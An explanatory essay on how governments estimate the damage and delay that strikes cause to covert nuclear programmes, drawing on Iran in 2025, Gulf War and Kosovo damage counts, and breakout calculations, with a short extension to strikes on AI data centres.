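# How reliable are damage and set-back estimates for strikes on covert weapons programmes and AI computing sites?

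## What does it mean to say that a strike set a programme back two years?

Battle damage assessment is the military process of judging what a strike did to its target. Analysts assessing a runway mostly need to know whether aircraft can still use it. When the target is a concealed weapons programme, governments also want to know how much time the programme has lost, and ministers and spokesmen usually announce this figure, in months or years. These estimates can differ widely. After Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, official judgements of the delay ranged from "maybe a few months" to "many years" (Davenport, 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*).

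The problem now extends to artificial intelligence. Attacks damaged data centres in the Gulf in 2026, and some strategists propose that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Anyone who makes or faces such a threat needs some idea of how much delay an attack would cause. Nuclear programmes provide a long record for checking such estimates, but reading it requires some nuclear vocabulary.

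### Uranium enrichment in brief

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variant) that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) describes the method now in commercial use. Operators feed a uranium gas into fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. One centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so engineers link many of them into a cascade. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5% uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium begins at 20%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%, according to NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019).

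The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, sends inspectors to such plants to verify that a state has declared all its nuclear material and activities and has diverted none of the material from peaceful use. The IAEA's *New Video* shows this work at a centrifuge plant in the Netherlands.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done at low enrichment levels. The physicist John Holdren calculates the figures for Iran in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (May 2026), using the separative work unit (SWU), a measure of the sorting that enrichment requires. Enriching uranium to 5% takes 71% of the work needed to reach 93%, the level that weapon designers are said to prefer. Reaching 60% takes 97% of it. Before the 2025 strikes Iran held about 440 kg at 60%, which had taken some 55,000 SWU to produce. Holdren estimates Iran's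 total capacity at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, so the stock represents between half a year's output and nearly a full year's. Raising all of it to 93% would take only about 1,500 SWU more. A raid that wrecks centrifuges does not undo this work unless it also destroys the stock or puts it out of reach.

### Damage, function and delay

Physical damage is what a strike broke, burned or buried at the site. Functional damage is what the site can no longer do, whatever it looks like. A set-back is a delay in reaching some goal. Public statements mix up the three, and often present evidence of physical damage as evidence of delay.

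The complex at Isfahan, where Iran may have been storing highly enriched uranium, shows how physical damage, lost function and delay can differ. American cruise missiles collapsed the entrances to its tunnels, cutting off access to whatever was inside. About two weeks after the raids, *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, by Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported that satellite imagery suggested Iran may have been able to repair the tunnels. Whether the closure delayed a bomb depends on whether Iran would have needed the material while the tunnels were shut. A strike can also destroy a site's function with little structural damage. Centrifuges are vulnerable to vibration, so an underground hall could lose every machine in it even if its walls and roof survived.

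Estimating the delay from the lost function requires an argument about what the programme has to do next. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, made such an argument in June 2025. He said that a bomb requires uranium metal and that the strikes had destroyed the plant at Isfahan that made it, and he suggested that the whereabouts of the enriched uranium therefore hardly mattered. The argument works if metal production was on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which determines the earliest finishing date. It fails if Iran had a second, undeclared workshop or could build one while other work continued, and photographs of the ruined plant cannot show whether either was the case.

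### The set-back and its baseline

A set-back is the extra time that a programme needs to reach a stated goal because of the strike. As a subtraction:

set-back = date reached with the strike − date the programme would have reached without it

Saying that a strike set a programme back two years means that the programme finishes two years later than it would have without the strike. If a state would have finished its first bomb in January 2027 but, because of an air raid, finishes it in January 2029, the raid set it back two years, regardless of how much of the site is still standing.

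A set-back is different from the time remaining until a state could have a weapon. A state that was one year from a bomb before a raid and is two years from one afterwards has been set back one year. Accounts of the same intelligence can switch between the two. Cancian and Park report that a leaked assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, put the set-back at "several months", and further on that it suggested Iran could have a weapon in nine months. Both figures can be right if Iran had been a few months from a weapon before the raids, but a reader who saw only the second could not work out how far the strikes had set the programme back.

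A set-back is the time between the date a programme would have reached its goal without the strike and the date it reaches that goal after the strike. Neither date is known in the days after a raid. The second may become known later, if the programme reaches its goal and outsiders find out. The first can never be observed, because the strike took place. Analysts have to infer it from what they believed about the programme beforehand, and any error in that belief changes the estimated set-back by the same amount. Suppose they thought a state was one year from a bomb when it was three years away, and the bomb arrives four years after the raid. They will credit the raid with three years of delay when it caused only one.

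A baseline for a weapon also depends on a decision to build one, and Davenport notes that neither the United States nor Israel presented intelligence suggesting that Iran had made that decision. An analyst might therefore mean the date on which Iran *could* have had a bomb if its leaders had given the order on the day of the strike, or the date on which it *would* have had one, given what they were likely to decide. Estimating the first date is a matter of engineering, while the second also requires a political forecast. If the leaders were never going to give the order, the second date does not exist and the set-back cannot be calculated from it. American University's *What Damage Did the US Do to Iran's Nuclear Program?*, an essay by a scholar of intelligence, makes a similar distinction between the condition of the buried plant at Fordow, a puzzle that enough evidence would solve, and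 how Iran's leaders will adapt, a mystery that no amount of evidence can solve because the leaders do not know either.

A set-back can be negative. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor provoked a far more focused and determined Iraqi effort to acquire nuclear weapons, according to an analysis from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. If the added effort outweighs the loss, the programme reaches its goal before its baseline date.

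### Which clock?

The subtraction also needs a goal, and a nuclear programme offers several. "Two years" might refer to

- rebuilding the damaged site to its former size,
- resuming the activity, at any scale and in any place,
- having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, or
- having a weapon that the state could use.

Each of these clocks has its own baseline and its own date after the strike, so a single raid produces several set-backs, which may differ widely. In June 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Iran would need years to rebuild its three main sites, while Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that it could resume enrichment within months. Both statements could be true, because Grossi was talking about "a few" cascades, and Iran had been running over a hundred, each with roughly 160 to 180 centrifuges.

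Holdren's figures show that Iran could make material for bombs with very little of its old enrichment plant. With a quarter of its 60% enriched stock and 1% of its former centrifuges, it could make about 70 kg of 93% enriched uranium in four and a half months, enough for three bombs of the more efficient implosion type. That assumes each surviving centrifuge provides about 5 separative work units (SWU) a year, the highest average for the old fleet that Holdren's totals allow. At the lowest, about 3 SWU, it would need about seven and a half months, which hardly changes the conclusion. Iran would have the material while 99% of its former centrifuges were still out of action, so the set-back would be shorter if measured by the time to make that material than by the time to rebuild the plant.

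The time to a weapon also includes turning the material into a bomb. Holdren reports that respectable estimates for this stage range from a month to a year, so the uncertainty about it alone is larger than many of the set-backs that officials announce. The total also depends on what counts as a weapon. Uranium enriched to 60% can fuel a powerful explosive without further enrichment, which shortens the wait. But such a bomb would be too heavy for a missile if it had the full yield of a 93% design, so whether it counts as usable depends on what the state wants it for.

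Officials often say how long a strike has set a programme back without saying which goal it has delayed. On 2 July 2025 the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said "We have degraded their program by one to two years at least", then that the figure was "probably closer to two years", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years*. He did not say what would take Iran two years longer. Al-Monitor (2025) treated the figure as the time Iran would need to rebuild its enrichment programme. For ABC News, Flaherty and Luna (2025), in *Iran's nuclear program knocked back 'closer to 2 years,' Pentagon says*, reported that Iran's ability to build a weapon was now "closer to two years" away. Their version changes the goal to building a weapon and treats the set-back as the total time remaining. Those two lengths of time are the same only if Iran could have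 had a weapon immediately before the strikes. Parnell added that the strikes had perhaps degraded even Iran's ambition to build a bomb. That may be so, but a loss of ambition should not be counted in the same time estimate as a loss of machinery.

Many specialists track breakout time, the time needed to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Within days of the ceasefire, Nephew (2025) observed in *Did the Attacks on Iran Succeed?* that the American and Israeli assessments focused on general damage and included little about breakout time. He took the leaked DIA figure to mean a few months added to breakout time, which is a third reading of that document.

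### The clocks for AI

Developers train and run advanced AI models on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A data centre houses these chips, often many thousands of them, with the power supply, cooling and networking that let them work as one machine. In a training run, which can last for weeks or months, the chips repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights can be stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models.

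Analysts can measure the time from a strike on a data centre to at least three different events. The first is the building's return to service. The second is when the developer, or the country, has the total processing capacity that the stated goal requires. The third is when some model can do a stated thing, such as a given kind of research or programming without human help.

Measures of delay for AI developers can differ as widely as the nuclear ones. Suppose a developer's total compute doubles every year and an attack destroys a tenth of it. If growth continues at the same rate, the developer reaches any later total about eight weeks late, even if the wrecked building never reopens. The delay in capability may be longer or shorter. Interrupting a training run might delay the developer more than the lost share of chips suggests. But better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations,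 so *effective* compute, which counts this improvement, can recover before the hardware does.

Model weights, like a stock of enriched uranium, store work already done and can outlast the machines that did it, but a developer can also copy weights to another site in advance, which is impossible with uranium. The baseline is also harder to fix for AI. A first bomb is a fairly definite event, whereas a level of AI capability is definite only if people agree on a test for it. The baseline date also depends on forecasts of chip supply, investment and algorithms, all of which were already changing before any strike.

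### What would make an estimate reliable

A reliable set-back estimate defines the period it measures, includes an honest statement of its uncertainty and turns out to be about right. The definition has to come first because, without it, there is no way to tell what would make the estimate right.

An estimate of a set-back should give a range and the probability that the true figure lies within it. "One to two years at least" has no upper limit and no probability, so only an unusually quick recovery could count against it. If an analyst instead gives a range of 12 to 24 months with an 80% probability, one strike cannot show whether that confidence was justified. Others can check it across many such estimates, because about four in five of the ranges should contain the outcome.

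Different kinds of evidence test different parts of a set-back estimate. Site visits are best for assessing physical and functional damage, because inspectors can count broken machines and test whether equipment runs, though they may miss whatever the state moved away beforehand. The programme's own records, if they ever become available, come closest to showing the baseline, since they contain the plans, budgets and unsolved technical problems from before the strike. But large technical projects often run late even without an attack, so the plans may not show when the programme would have finished. Participants can explain what the documents leave out, such as which problem was holding up the work, but scientists and officials may have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own part in the programme.

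Later milestones, such as the restart of the first cascade, show when a programme reached a given point after a strike, but they don't improve the estimate of when it would have got there without one. Milestones that are never reached are the hardest to interpret. Cancian and Park point out that Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, but that alone cannot show how long rebuilding would have taken if Syria's leaders had tried.

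## How is damage assessed when nobody can visit the site?

Every set-back estimate starts from a judgement of what the strike did to the site, which analysts of covert programmes usually have to make from a distance. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribes a standard method for making this judgement to the US armed forces in instruction CJCSI 3162. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) still teaches that method.

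### From the crater to the target system

Analysts first assess physical damage. They compare images from before and after the attack, look at any video from the weapon or aircraft, and grade the damage on a scale from no damage to destroyed. They can send a first report within hours of receiving the evidence, and it may rest on a single source.

They then assess functional damage and, if the target can no longer function, estimate how long the enemy will need to repair or replace it. They infer most of this from the physical damage and check it against intercepted messages and other intelligence. The assessment usually takes a day or more, and much longer for a complicated plant. The estimated recovery time is the closest thing in the doctrine to a set-back estimate, but it covers one target rather than the whole programme.

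The widest assessment covers the target system, meaning all the sites, supplies and people that produce a capability. For uranium enrichment, the system includes the power supply, the plants that make the feed gas, the workshops that build centrifuges and the halls where they run. Losing one hall may matter little if another has spare room, but a great deal if the lost hall held the only centrifuges that worked properly. Analysts need days or weeks for this assessment, sometimes longer, and revise it as evidence comes in.

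Analysts also label each finding as possible, probable or confirmed. They can confirm that a roof has collapsed and still rate the loss of the equipment under it as only possible. Public statements often blur such differences. Brad Bowman, a former US Army officer at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told The Washington Times (2026) that readers should look closely at whether officials call a target "struck", "damaged" or "destroyed". An enemy can repair a damaged target, sometimes quickly.

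### What each kind of evidence can show

Video from the aircraft or the weapon shows where the weapon arrived. A camera in the nose of a bomb stops transmitting on impact, so it doesn't record the explosion. A camera on the aircraft may record the flash and smoke, but it can't show what is under a roof, and a good decoy looks like a real target. Some attacks produce no useful video. When a reporter asked General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in the Kosovo war of 1999, what a B-52 raid had destroyed, he replied that area bombing did not generate video as precision-guided weapons would.

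When nobody can reach a site, analysts usually start with optical satellite images. By comparing images from before and after a strike, they may find collapsed tunnels or changes in the shape of the ground that suggest damage below, as American University's essay explains. The images show only surfaces, and cloud blocks them. During the Kosovo campaign, cloud covered at least half the sky 72% of the time and only 21 of 78 days had good weather overall, according to *Disjointed War*, a history by RAND, an American research organisation. Drones can fly under some of the cloud and view a building from several sides. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told The Washington Times that they provide "pretty good" damage assessment, but only for a force that controls the air and is willing to lose some of them.

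Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses, so they work at night and through cloud. Analysts can compare the returning signals from two passes to detect very small ground movements, including subsidence above a collapsed cavity. But a strike can destroy all the machines in a hall without moving its roof, and digging or heavy traffic also disturbs the surface. Thermal images show the heat given off by running machinery and its cooling equipment, so a site that has gone cold has probably stopped work. The strike may have destroyed the machines, the power may have failed, or the operators may have switched everything off.

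Seismometers record the tremor from an explosion, which can help establish when it happened and how large it was, but not how many machines it broke. Environmental sensors can detect radiation, or particles and gases, that have leaked from the site. A leak of uranium compounds would be good evidence that equipment holding them had broken open, but the absence of a leak is hard to interpret. The equipment may be intact, the operators may have emptied it beforehand, or a collapsed tunnel may have sealed the material in.

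Intercepts and human sources can reveal what the people running a site know but sensors miss. American University's essay points out that Iranian officials presumably know how much equipment they removed before the 2025 strikes. However, staff who have not yet got back into a tunnel may be guessing at the damage too. They may also play down the loss to nervous superiors, or exaggerate it if they suspect that someone is listening. A spy's report may take weeks to arrive, and it is hard to check when there is only one spy.

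When analysts can't observe the damage to a target of known design, they can estimate it from roughly how deep the bomb penetrates and how its blast and shock travel. But planners used similar calculations to choose the bomb, so an assessment that relies on them will tend to agree with the plan, whether or not the strike worked.

### One buried hall

Suppose an air force drops several heavy penetrating bombs on a centrifuge hall 80 metres inside a mountain. The next morning, a satellite photographs a neat hole in the slope, surrounded by dust and broken rock from the explosion. Analysts can say with confidence from this image that the bombs entered the mountain at that point, but they need several steps of inference to estimate the condition of the centrifuges.

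Analysts have to work out where the hole is in relation to the underground hall. They may have photographs from the years when the state was digging its tunnels, or a plan that a spy obtained, but if they have the hall's position wrong by twenty metres, the bombs could have hit above solid rock. The width of the hole is a poor guide to the depth of the explosion, so they estimate the depth from the weight, speed and angle of the bombs and the hardness of the rock, which they may know only from geological maps. They must then judge whether the centrifuges were still in the hall and, if so, whether the explosion was close enough for the shock to wreck them.

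A conclusion that depends on several likely steps can be much less likely than any one of them. As an invented example, suppose analysts put the chance that the bombs exploded close enough at 80%, the chance that the shock then wrecked the machines at 90%, and the chance that the operators had left the machines in place at 80%. The probability that the strike destroyed the machines is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 58%.

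Dropping more bombs helps less than one might expect because, if the hall is deeper than the analysts believe, they may all fall short for the same reason. A dozen bombs would make success almost certain if each one's chance of failing were independent of the others'. American University's essay quotes the White House's argument that so many heavy bombs must have obliterated the hall at Fordow. That argument depends on the analysts' depth estimate being right.

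Evidence from the following weeks may not settle the matter either. The site goes cold, but the operators would have shut it down anyway. Trucks and diggers at the entrance could be there to rescue machines, clear wreckage or seal the tunnel for good. Analysts may become more confident that the hall is out of use without learning whether its contents could run again elsewhere. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that surviving equipment at Iran's sites might be damaged or seriously damaged, and that his agency could establish this only when its inspectors returned.

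### Iraqi tanks in 1991

Tanks are a much easier test of the method because they stand above ground, analysts know what they look like, and people can sometimes count the wrecks after a war. Even so, US Central Command, which ran the 1991 war against Iraq, and the CIA disagreed sharply about how many Iraqi tanks air attacks had destroyed before the ground offensive. The number mattered because commanders wanted to destroy about half of Iraq's armour before sending in ground troops.

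Central Command worked mainly from pilots' reports and aircraft video, and reduced the pilots' claims to allow for mistakes. The CIA looked for damage it could confirm in satellite photographs, and its total was far lower. Pilots tend to overcount, because several may attack the same tank or hit one that has already been destroyed. Analysts using photographs can undercount, because a small bomb may burn out the inside of a tank and leave a hull that looks intact from above.

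In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the Pentagon called its own damage assessment slow and inadequate. A congressional inquiry concluded the following year that Central Command had substantially overstated the number of tanks destroyed. The CIA used a stricter standard that required visible damage, so its count may have missed wrecked tanks that looked intact.

### Kosovo in 1999

Kosovo allows a closer check because Yugoslav forces left at the end of the war, so investigators could search the places where pilots had reported hits. *Disjointed War* brings together the main counts. On 10 June 1999, the Pentagon presented figures for tanks, armoured personnel carriers and artillery without saying whether these had been destroyed, damaged or only attacked. Defense Secretary William Cohen told reporters that the campaign had destroyed more than half of the artillery and over a third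 of the armoured vehicles in Kosovo.

NATO published a review that September. Its assessors visited 429 locations and reviewed the reports of pilots who believed they had hit something, which covered 1,955 missions according to CBS News (1999). They accepted a report as a "successful strike" if at least two kinds of source supported it, such as the pilot's mission report, cockpit video, satellite images, interviews with air controllers or findings on the ground. The table compares the Pentagon's June figures with the strikes NATO accepted and the wrecks investigators found.

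| | Pentagon, June 1999 | NATO review, September 1999 | Wrecks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled artillery | 120 | 93 | 26 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

For tanks and self-propelled artillery, the June figure was about 30% higher than the number of strikes NATO later accepted, but more than four times the number of wrecks. For artillery and mortars, it was over 22 times the number of wrecks. Whether it is fairer to compare the June figure with accepted strikes or with wrecks depends on what happened in the strikes that left no wreck.

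The Independent, a British newspaper, reported how NATO had reached its figure of 93 successful strikes. NATO examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators found wrecks for 26, and NATO accepted another 67 based on multiple sources. Of the rest, 19 were duplicate reports, 9 were hits on decoys and 60 could not be confirmed. Some of those 60 may have been real hits, so 93 is not an upper limit. A strike counted as successful if an aircraft had delivered its weapon on what appeared to be a valid target, so the figure is not a count of destroyed vehicles. In Hansard (2000), the record of the British parliament, a defence minister nonetheless described the 93 as vehicles "destroyed or damaged".

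NATO's two-source rule was also weaker than it sounds, because a pilot's report and the video from the same aircraft counted as two sources. Both recorded the attack from the same position, and a convincing decoy could mislead both. A NATO pilot who flew in the campaign recalled in an NDU Press article (2019) that the Yugoslav army used many decoys.

### The dispute over the missing wrecks

In May 2000 the American magazine *Newsweek* accused the US Air Force of suppressing a far lower count. Dejevsky (2000) reported in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* that the magazine had obtained an internal document logging 58 accurate strikes, against the 744 NATO had "confirmed" at the end of the war. *Newsweek*'s well-known figure of 14 destroyed tanks is consistent with NATO's own findings. NATO had published a total of 26 wrecks eight months before *Newsweek*'s report, and the minister's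 answer in Hansard divides these into 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. *Newsweek* and NATO disagreed about the other 67 strikes.

The Air Force's defenders objected to how *Newsweek* had used the document. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, it was a working draft of one volume of a two-volume study, dated 3 August 1999, and the general in charge of the Air Force's analysis denied that anyone had suppressed a report. The magazine's *True Blue* (2000) adds that the team had gone to Kosovo to learn how well various munitions worked. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, so it is not a neutral source, but RAND's researchers describe the team's task in the same way. A team that studies what bombs did to the equipment it can find will produce a minimum count of hits, which leaves out anything the enemy has taken away.

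NATO argued that the Yugoslavs had removed much of their damaged equipment. Brigadier General John Corley, who led its review, said that armies routinely clear the battlefield after fighting, and that his assessors had found extensive evidence of quick removal. The Independent noted that this evidence included tracks on the ground. But the munitions team, which visited almost all the sites in the pilots' reports, found no drag marks from removed equipment.

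*Disjointed War* questions whether Yugoslav forces removed many wrecks. They had few vehicles that could move a wrecked tank and were under constant threat from the air, and it's unclear why they would have taken that risk for equipment beyond repair. The units that drove out of Kosovo in June looked combat-ready, with plenty of undamaged equipment. The paper concludes that the extent of the damage remains uncertain but that strikes probably destroyed few vehicles outright. Some bombs may have landed too far from a tank to harm it, and others may have broken a track or an engine that the crew could repair on the spot.

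Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Under a 1996 agreement, it reported its equipment to its neighbours every year. Between the start of 1999 and the start of 2000, its declared tanks fell from 1,025 to 1,016, its armoured carriers and infantry fighting vehicles from 787 to 767, and its artillery and mortars from 3,413 to 3,398. The RAND researchers warn that the declarations may have been untruthful and that equipment totals change for many reasons. The declarations can't be a simple record of losses, because the declared fall of nine tanks is smaller than the 14 wrecked tanks that NATO found. Still, if strikes had destroyed 93 tanks and self-propelled guns, Yugoslavia would have had to replace or conceal most of the loss.

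The claims differed most from the ground evidence at Mount Pastrik, near the Albanian border. Kosovar Albanian rebels fought Yugoslav troops there near the end of the war while NATO aircraft, including B-52s, bombed the area. The Pentagon's June briefing reported that Yugoslav losses rose steeply in the last two weeks of the war. Admiral James Ellis, a senior US commander in the campaign, thought air strikes had become effective against armour only once the rebels attacked. A pilot at Clark's September press conference said the bombing had destroyed "quite a few vehicles". The munitions team searched the area extensively and found no destroyed vehicles or fragments of them.

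In September, Clark defended the campaign mainly by saying that it had kept Yugoslav equipment hidden and ineffective. This is a claim about functional damage, and it could be true even if the bombs had destroyed very little. He also said that NATO had never thought it had destroyed even half of the equipment, which is hard to reconcile with Cohen's statement about the artillery. Cohen and Shelton (2000) also claimed functional damage, writing in the Pentagon's official report that the campaign had degraded Yugoslavia's ability to wage military operations. The RAND researchers accept that Yugoslav troops had to disperse and hide. But those troops still carried out large-scale ethnic cleansing in April with little hindrance from NATO, and they drove the rebels at Mount Pastrik back almost to where they had started. The number of Yugoslav ground forces in Kosovo more than tripled during the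 bombing.

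## How is damage turned into months or years?

Even with a perfect count of wrecked machines, analysts need a model of the work the programme still had to do before they can estimate a delay. The model has to show which tasks could run at the same time and which had to wait for others. Governments and companies have planned large projects with such models since the late 1950s, using a technique called the critical-path method.

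### The critical path

An analyst using the method lists the tasks, estimates how long each will take and records which ones must finish before others can start. The analyst can then work out the critical path and the earliest finishing date. Tasks off the critical path have slack, which means they can run late by a certain amount without delaying the project.

Suppose a state needs 10 months to produce the material for a bomb, 14 months to design the weapon and 12 months to build a missile to deliver it. Separate teams start all three tasks on the same day, so the programme finishes after 14 months, when the design is ready. Material production has four months of slack.

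Now suppose that an air raid damages the enrichment plant on the day the work starts. If repairs add 3 months, the material arrives in month 13, still before the design is ready in month 14, and the raid doesn't delay the weapon. If repairs add 12 months, the material arrives in month 22 and the raid delays the weapon by 8 months. An official who announced that the raid had set the plant back a year would be right, but the delay to the weapon would be 4 months shorter than that.

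US intelligence applied the same logic to Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment so that it would need at least a year to make the material for one bomb. Intelligence analysts thought that the other steps would also take a year and that Iran could do them at the same time, so they estimated about one year in all. By March 2022, after the agreement had broken down, US officials estimated that Iran could make the material in as little as one week. The following month, a State Department official said that the other steps would still take about a year. On those figures, a raid could have delayed the material by more than eleven months without delaying the first bomb.

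That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate for the other steps. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, said Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but did not explain his assumptions. If he was right, there was much less slack, and the same raid would have caused months of delay.

A strike can also destroy a plant that the programme no longer needs. *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, lists Iran's only plant for concentrating uranium ore as likely destroyed, and its only plant for turning the concentrate into gas for centrifuges as destroyed. Losing these plants would delay Iran if it had to start again from ore, but not if it could still reach its stock of enriched gas.

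### Plants that may not exist

Suppose the state in the example also has a small hidden enrichment plant that could supply the material 15 months after the raid. Without the raid, the hidden plant would make no difference, because the main plant would finish sooner. If the raid adds 12 months to the main plant's work, the hidden plant cuts the set-back from 8 months to 1.

If analysts put the chance that the hidden plant exists at 30%, the expected delay is

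0.3 × 1 month + 0.7 × 8 months = 5.9 months

The delay of 5.9 months is an average of two cases, and neither would produce a delay of that length. A minister who heard "about six months" would expect the weapon around month 20. By then the state would either have had it for five months or still be two months away. It would be clearer to report a 30% chance of a weapon by month 15, and otherwise a weapon in month 22.

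The average also falls from 7.3 months to 3.8 months if the chance of a hidden plant rises from 10% to 60%. Published analyses of Iran often describe this chance in words. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calls it "credible" that Iran has hidden one or more cascades, because the IAEA has been unable to monitor Iran's centrifuge manufacturing since 2021. Readers could reasonably take "credible" to mean either 10% or 60%.

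Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, calculates that Iran would have a hidden stock of over 1,300 advanced centrifuges if it had made 10% more machines than it installed at its declared sites between February 2021 and May 2025. The 10% is an illustrative assumption, so the calculation doesn't show how likely such a stock is.

The US government's one-year estimate from 2015 covered only Iran's declared sites, even though the government thought Iran was more likely to make bomb material at covert ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of covert production. The omission mattered less because the estimate was mainly used to negotiate limits on known equipment, but an estimate of how much delay a strike caused needs to include covert production.

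### Breakout estimates

In the example, the time to produce the material was simply given. Analysts of a real enrichment programme calculate it by dividing the work that remains by the capacity to do it:

time to produce material = enrichment work still needed (SWU) ÷ surviving capacity (SWU per year)

A stock of enriched uranium reduces the work that centrifuges still have to do. Goldston calculates that raising all of Iran's 60% enriched uranium to 90% would take only 564 separative work units (SWU) and yield material for nine weapons, at about 63 SWU each. He estimates from IAEA reports that one cascade of 175 of Iran's IR-6 centrifuges supplies 912 SWU a year, so it could make the material for one weapon every 25 days.

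Holdren's figure for finishing the same stock, about 1,500 SWU, is nearly three times as high. He assumed enrichment to 93%, but most of the difference comes from the treatment of waste. Enrichment splits uranium into an enriched product and a depleted waste, and extracting more of the uranium-235 from the waste takes more work. The standard formula for separative work gives Goldston's figure if the waste contains 20% uranium-235, and Holdren's if it contains about 0.3%. Goldston's method saves work but produces fewer bombs from the same stock. Either way, the remaining work is tiny compared with the 55,000 SWU Iran had already done.

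Because so little work remains, losing most of the centrifuges may cause only a short delay. Iran Watch estimated how long hypothetical secret plants of different sizes would need to make the material for five weapons. The table compares two of them, one with three times as many centrifuges as the other.

| Starting material | Work needed (SWU) | With 3,132 centrifuges | With 1,044 centrifuges | Difference |
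|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 561 | 15 days | 45 days | 30 days |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 5,987 | 153 days | 473 days | 320 days |
| Natural uranium | 19,464 | 496 days | 1,535 days | 1,039 days |

Losing two-thirds of the centrifuges roughly triples the time in every row. That adds a month for a state with enough 60% enriched uranium and almost three years for a state starting from natural uranium. The extra month could easily make no difference to the finish date if the design team is still working. Losing the uranium stock can therefore matter more than losing centrifuges. If the larger plant kept all its centrifuges but had to start from 5% material instead of 60%, it would need an extra 138 days.

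These times exclude building the plant and installing the machines. They also assume that the state can reach its uranium. If rubble blocks access to the stock for six months, the 15 days of enrichment begin only after those six months. The state then has to turn the enriched gas into finished metal parts, which takes one to three weeks according to the IAEA figures that Goldston cites.

Some analysts publish a range as well as a central estimate. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, put Iran's breakout time in February 2020 at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. They used a cascade calculation, computer simulations and operating data from Iranian centrifuges. Such evidence can show how fast known machines work but not whether there are others. By May 2025 Iran had far more enriched uranium and better machines, and the Defense Intelligence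 Agency's estimate was "probably less than one week". An analyst who used the 2020 estimate to assess a strike in 2025 would have greatly overstated the time Iran needed for this step.

### When the state keeps adding machines

Dividing work by capacity assumes constant capacity, but a state recovering from a strike will usually be installing more centrifuges. *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 essay on the proposed terms of a new nuclear deal with Iran, includes a simple model of this. The 2015 agreement allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge and to keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. The model assumes that Iran starts from roughly those limits and adds two cascades of the same centrifuges a month. Iran would then have the material for a bomb in about nine months, or closer to a year including the time needed to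 rearrange its cascades.

In 2025 Iran was installing closer to six cascades a month, and its newer centrifuges did several times as much work. With that rate and those machines, the model's estimate falls to four or five months. If Iran starts with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium, the estimate rises only to six or seven months. The essay is about a deal, but the same calculation applies to a strike that destroyed every centrifuge and all the enriched uranium without slowing the installation of new machines.

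The model gives such short times because each month's new centrifuges add to those already running. If a state starts from nothing and installs machines at a steady rate, the total work done grows with the square of the time, so four times as much work takes only twice as long. The essay acknowledges that the installation rate is the weak point. In 2025 Iran may have been drawing on machines it had made earlier, and attacks have since damaged its centrifuge factories. If it has no spare machines and can make only a few, recovery will take much longer, but outsiders know little about how many spares it has or how many it can make.

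### The baseline and the state's response

The example treated 14 months for weapon design as a known figure. Analysts might instead think the design will take either 9 or 19 months, with equal probability, which still averages 14. If it takes 9 months, the missile becomes the longest task and the programme would have finished in month 12 without a raid. A raid that delays the material until month 22 therefore sets the programme back 10 months. If the design takes 19 months, the same raid sets it back 3 months. The expected delay is 6.5 months, but an analyst who used only the average design time would calculate 8.

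Inconsistent assumptions can cause a larger error. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that analysts often base breakout estimates on worst-case scenarios, in which the state works as fast as it can. The State Department official's one-year figure was likewise based on Iran's "fastest reasonable path" past the gaps in its knowledge. Worst-case estimates are sensible for a warning, but both dates in a set-back calculation need to use the same assumptions. Suppose the earliest possible date for a bomb is month 14 without a raid and month 22 with one, and the most likely dates are months 20 and 28. The raid causes a delay of 8 months on either basis. An analyst who compares the earliest date without a raid to the most likely date with one will wrongly report a delay of 14 months.

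The set-back also depends on what the state's leaders decide. Suppose they had not yet ordered a bomb and, without the raid, would have done so a year later and had one in month 26. If the raid prompts them to give the order at once, they have one in month 22, four months earlier, even though the raid set the enrichment plant back a year. Iraq's enlarged effort after 1981 suggests that this is a real possibility.

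If the leaders abandon the bomb, there is no finishing date, so there is no delay to average. Analysts can still estimate the probability that the state will stop and, separately, the delay if it carries on.

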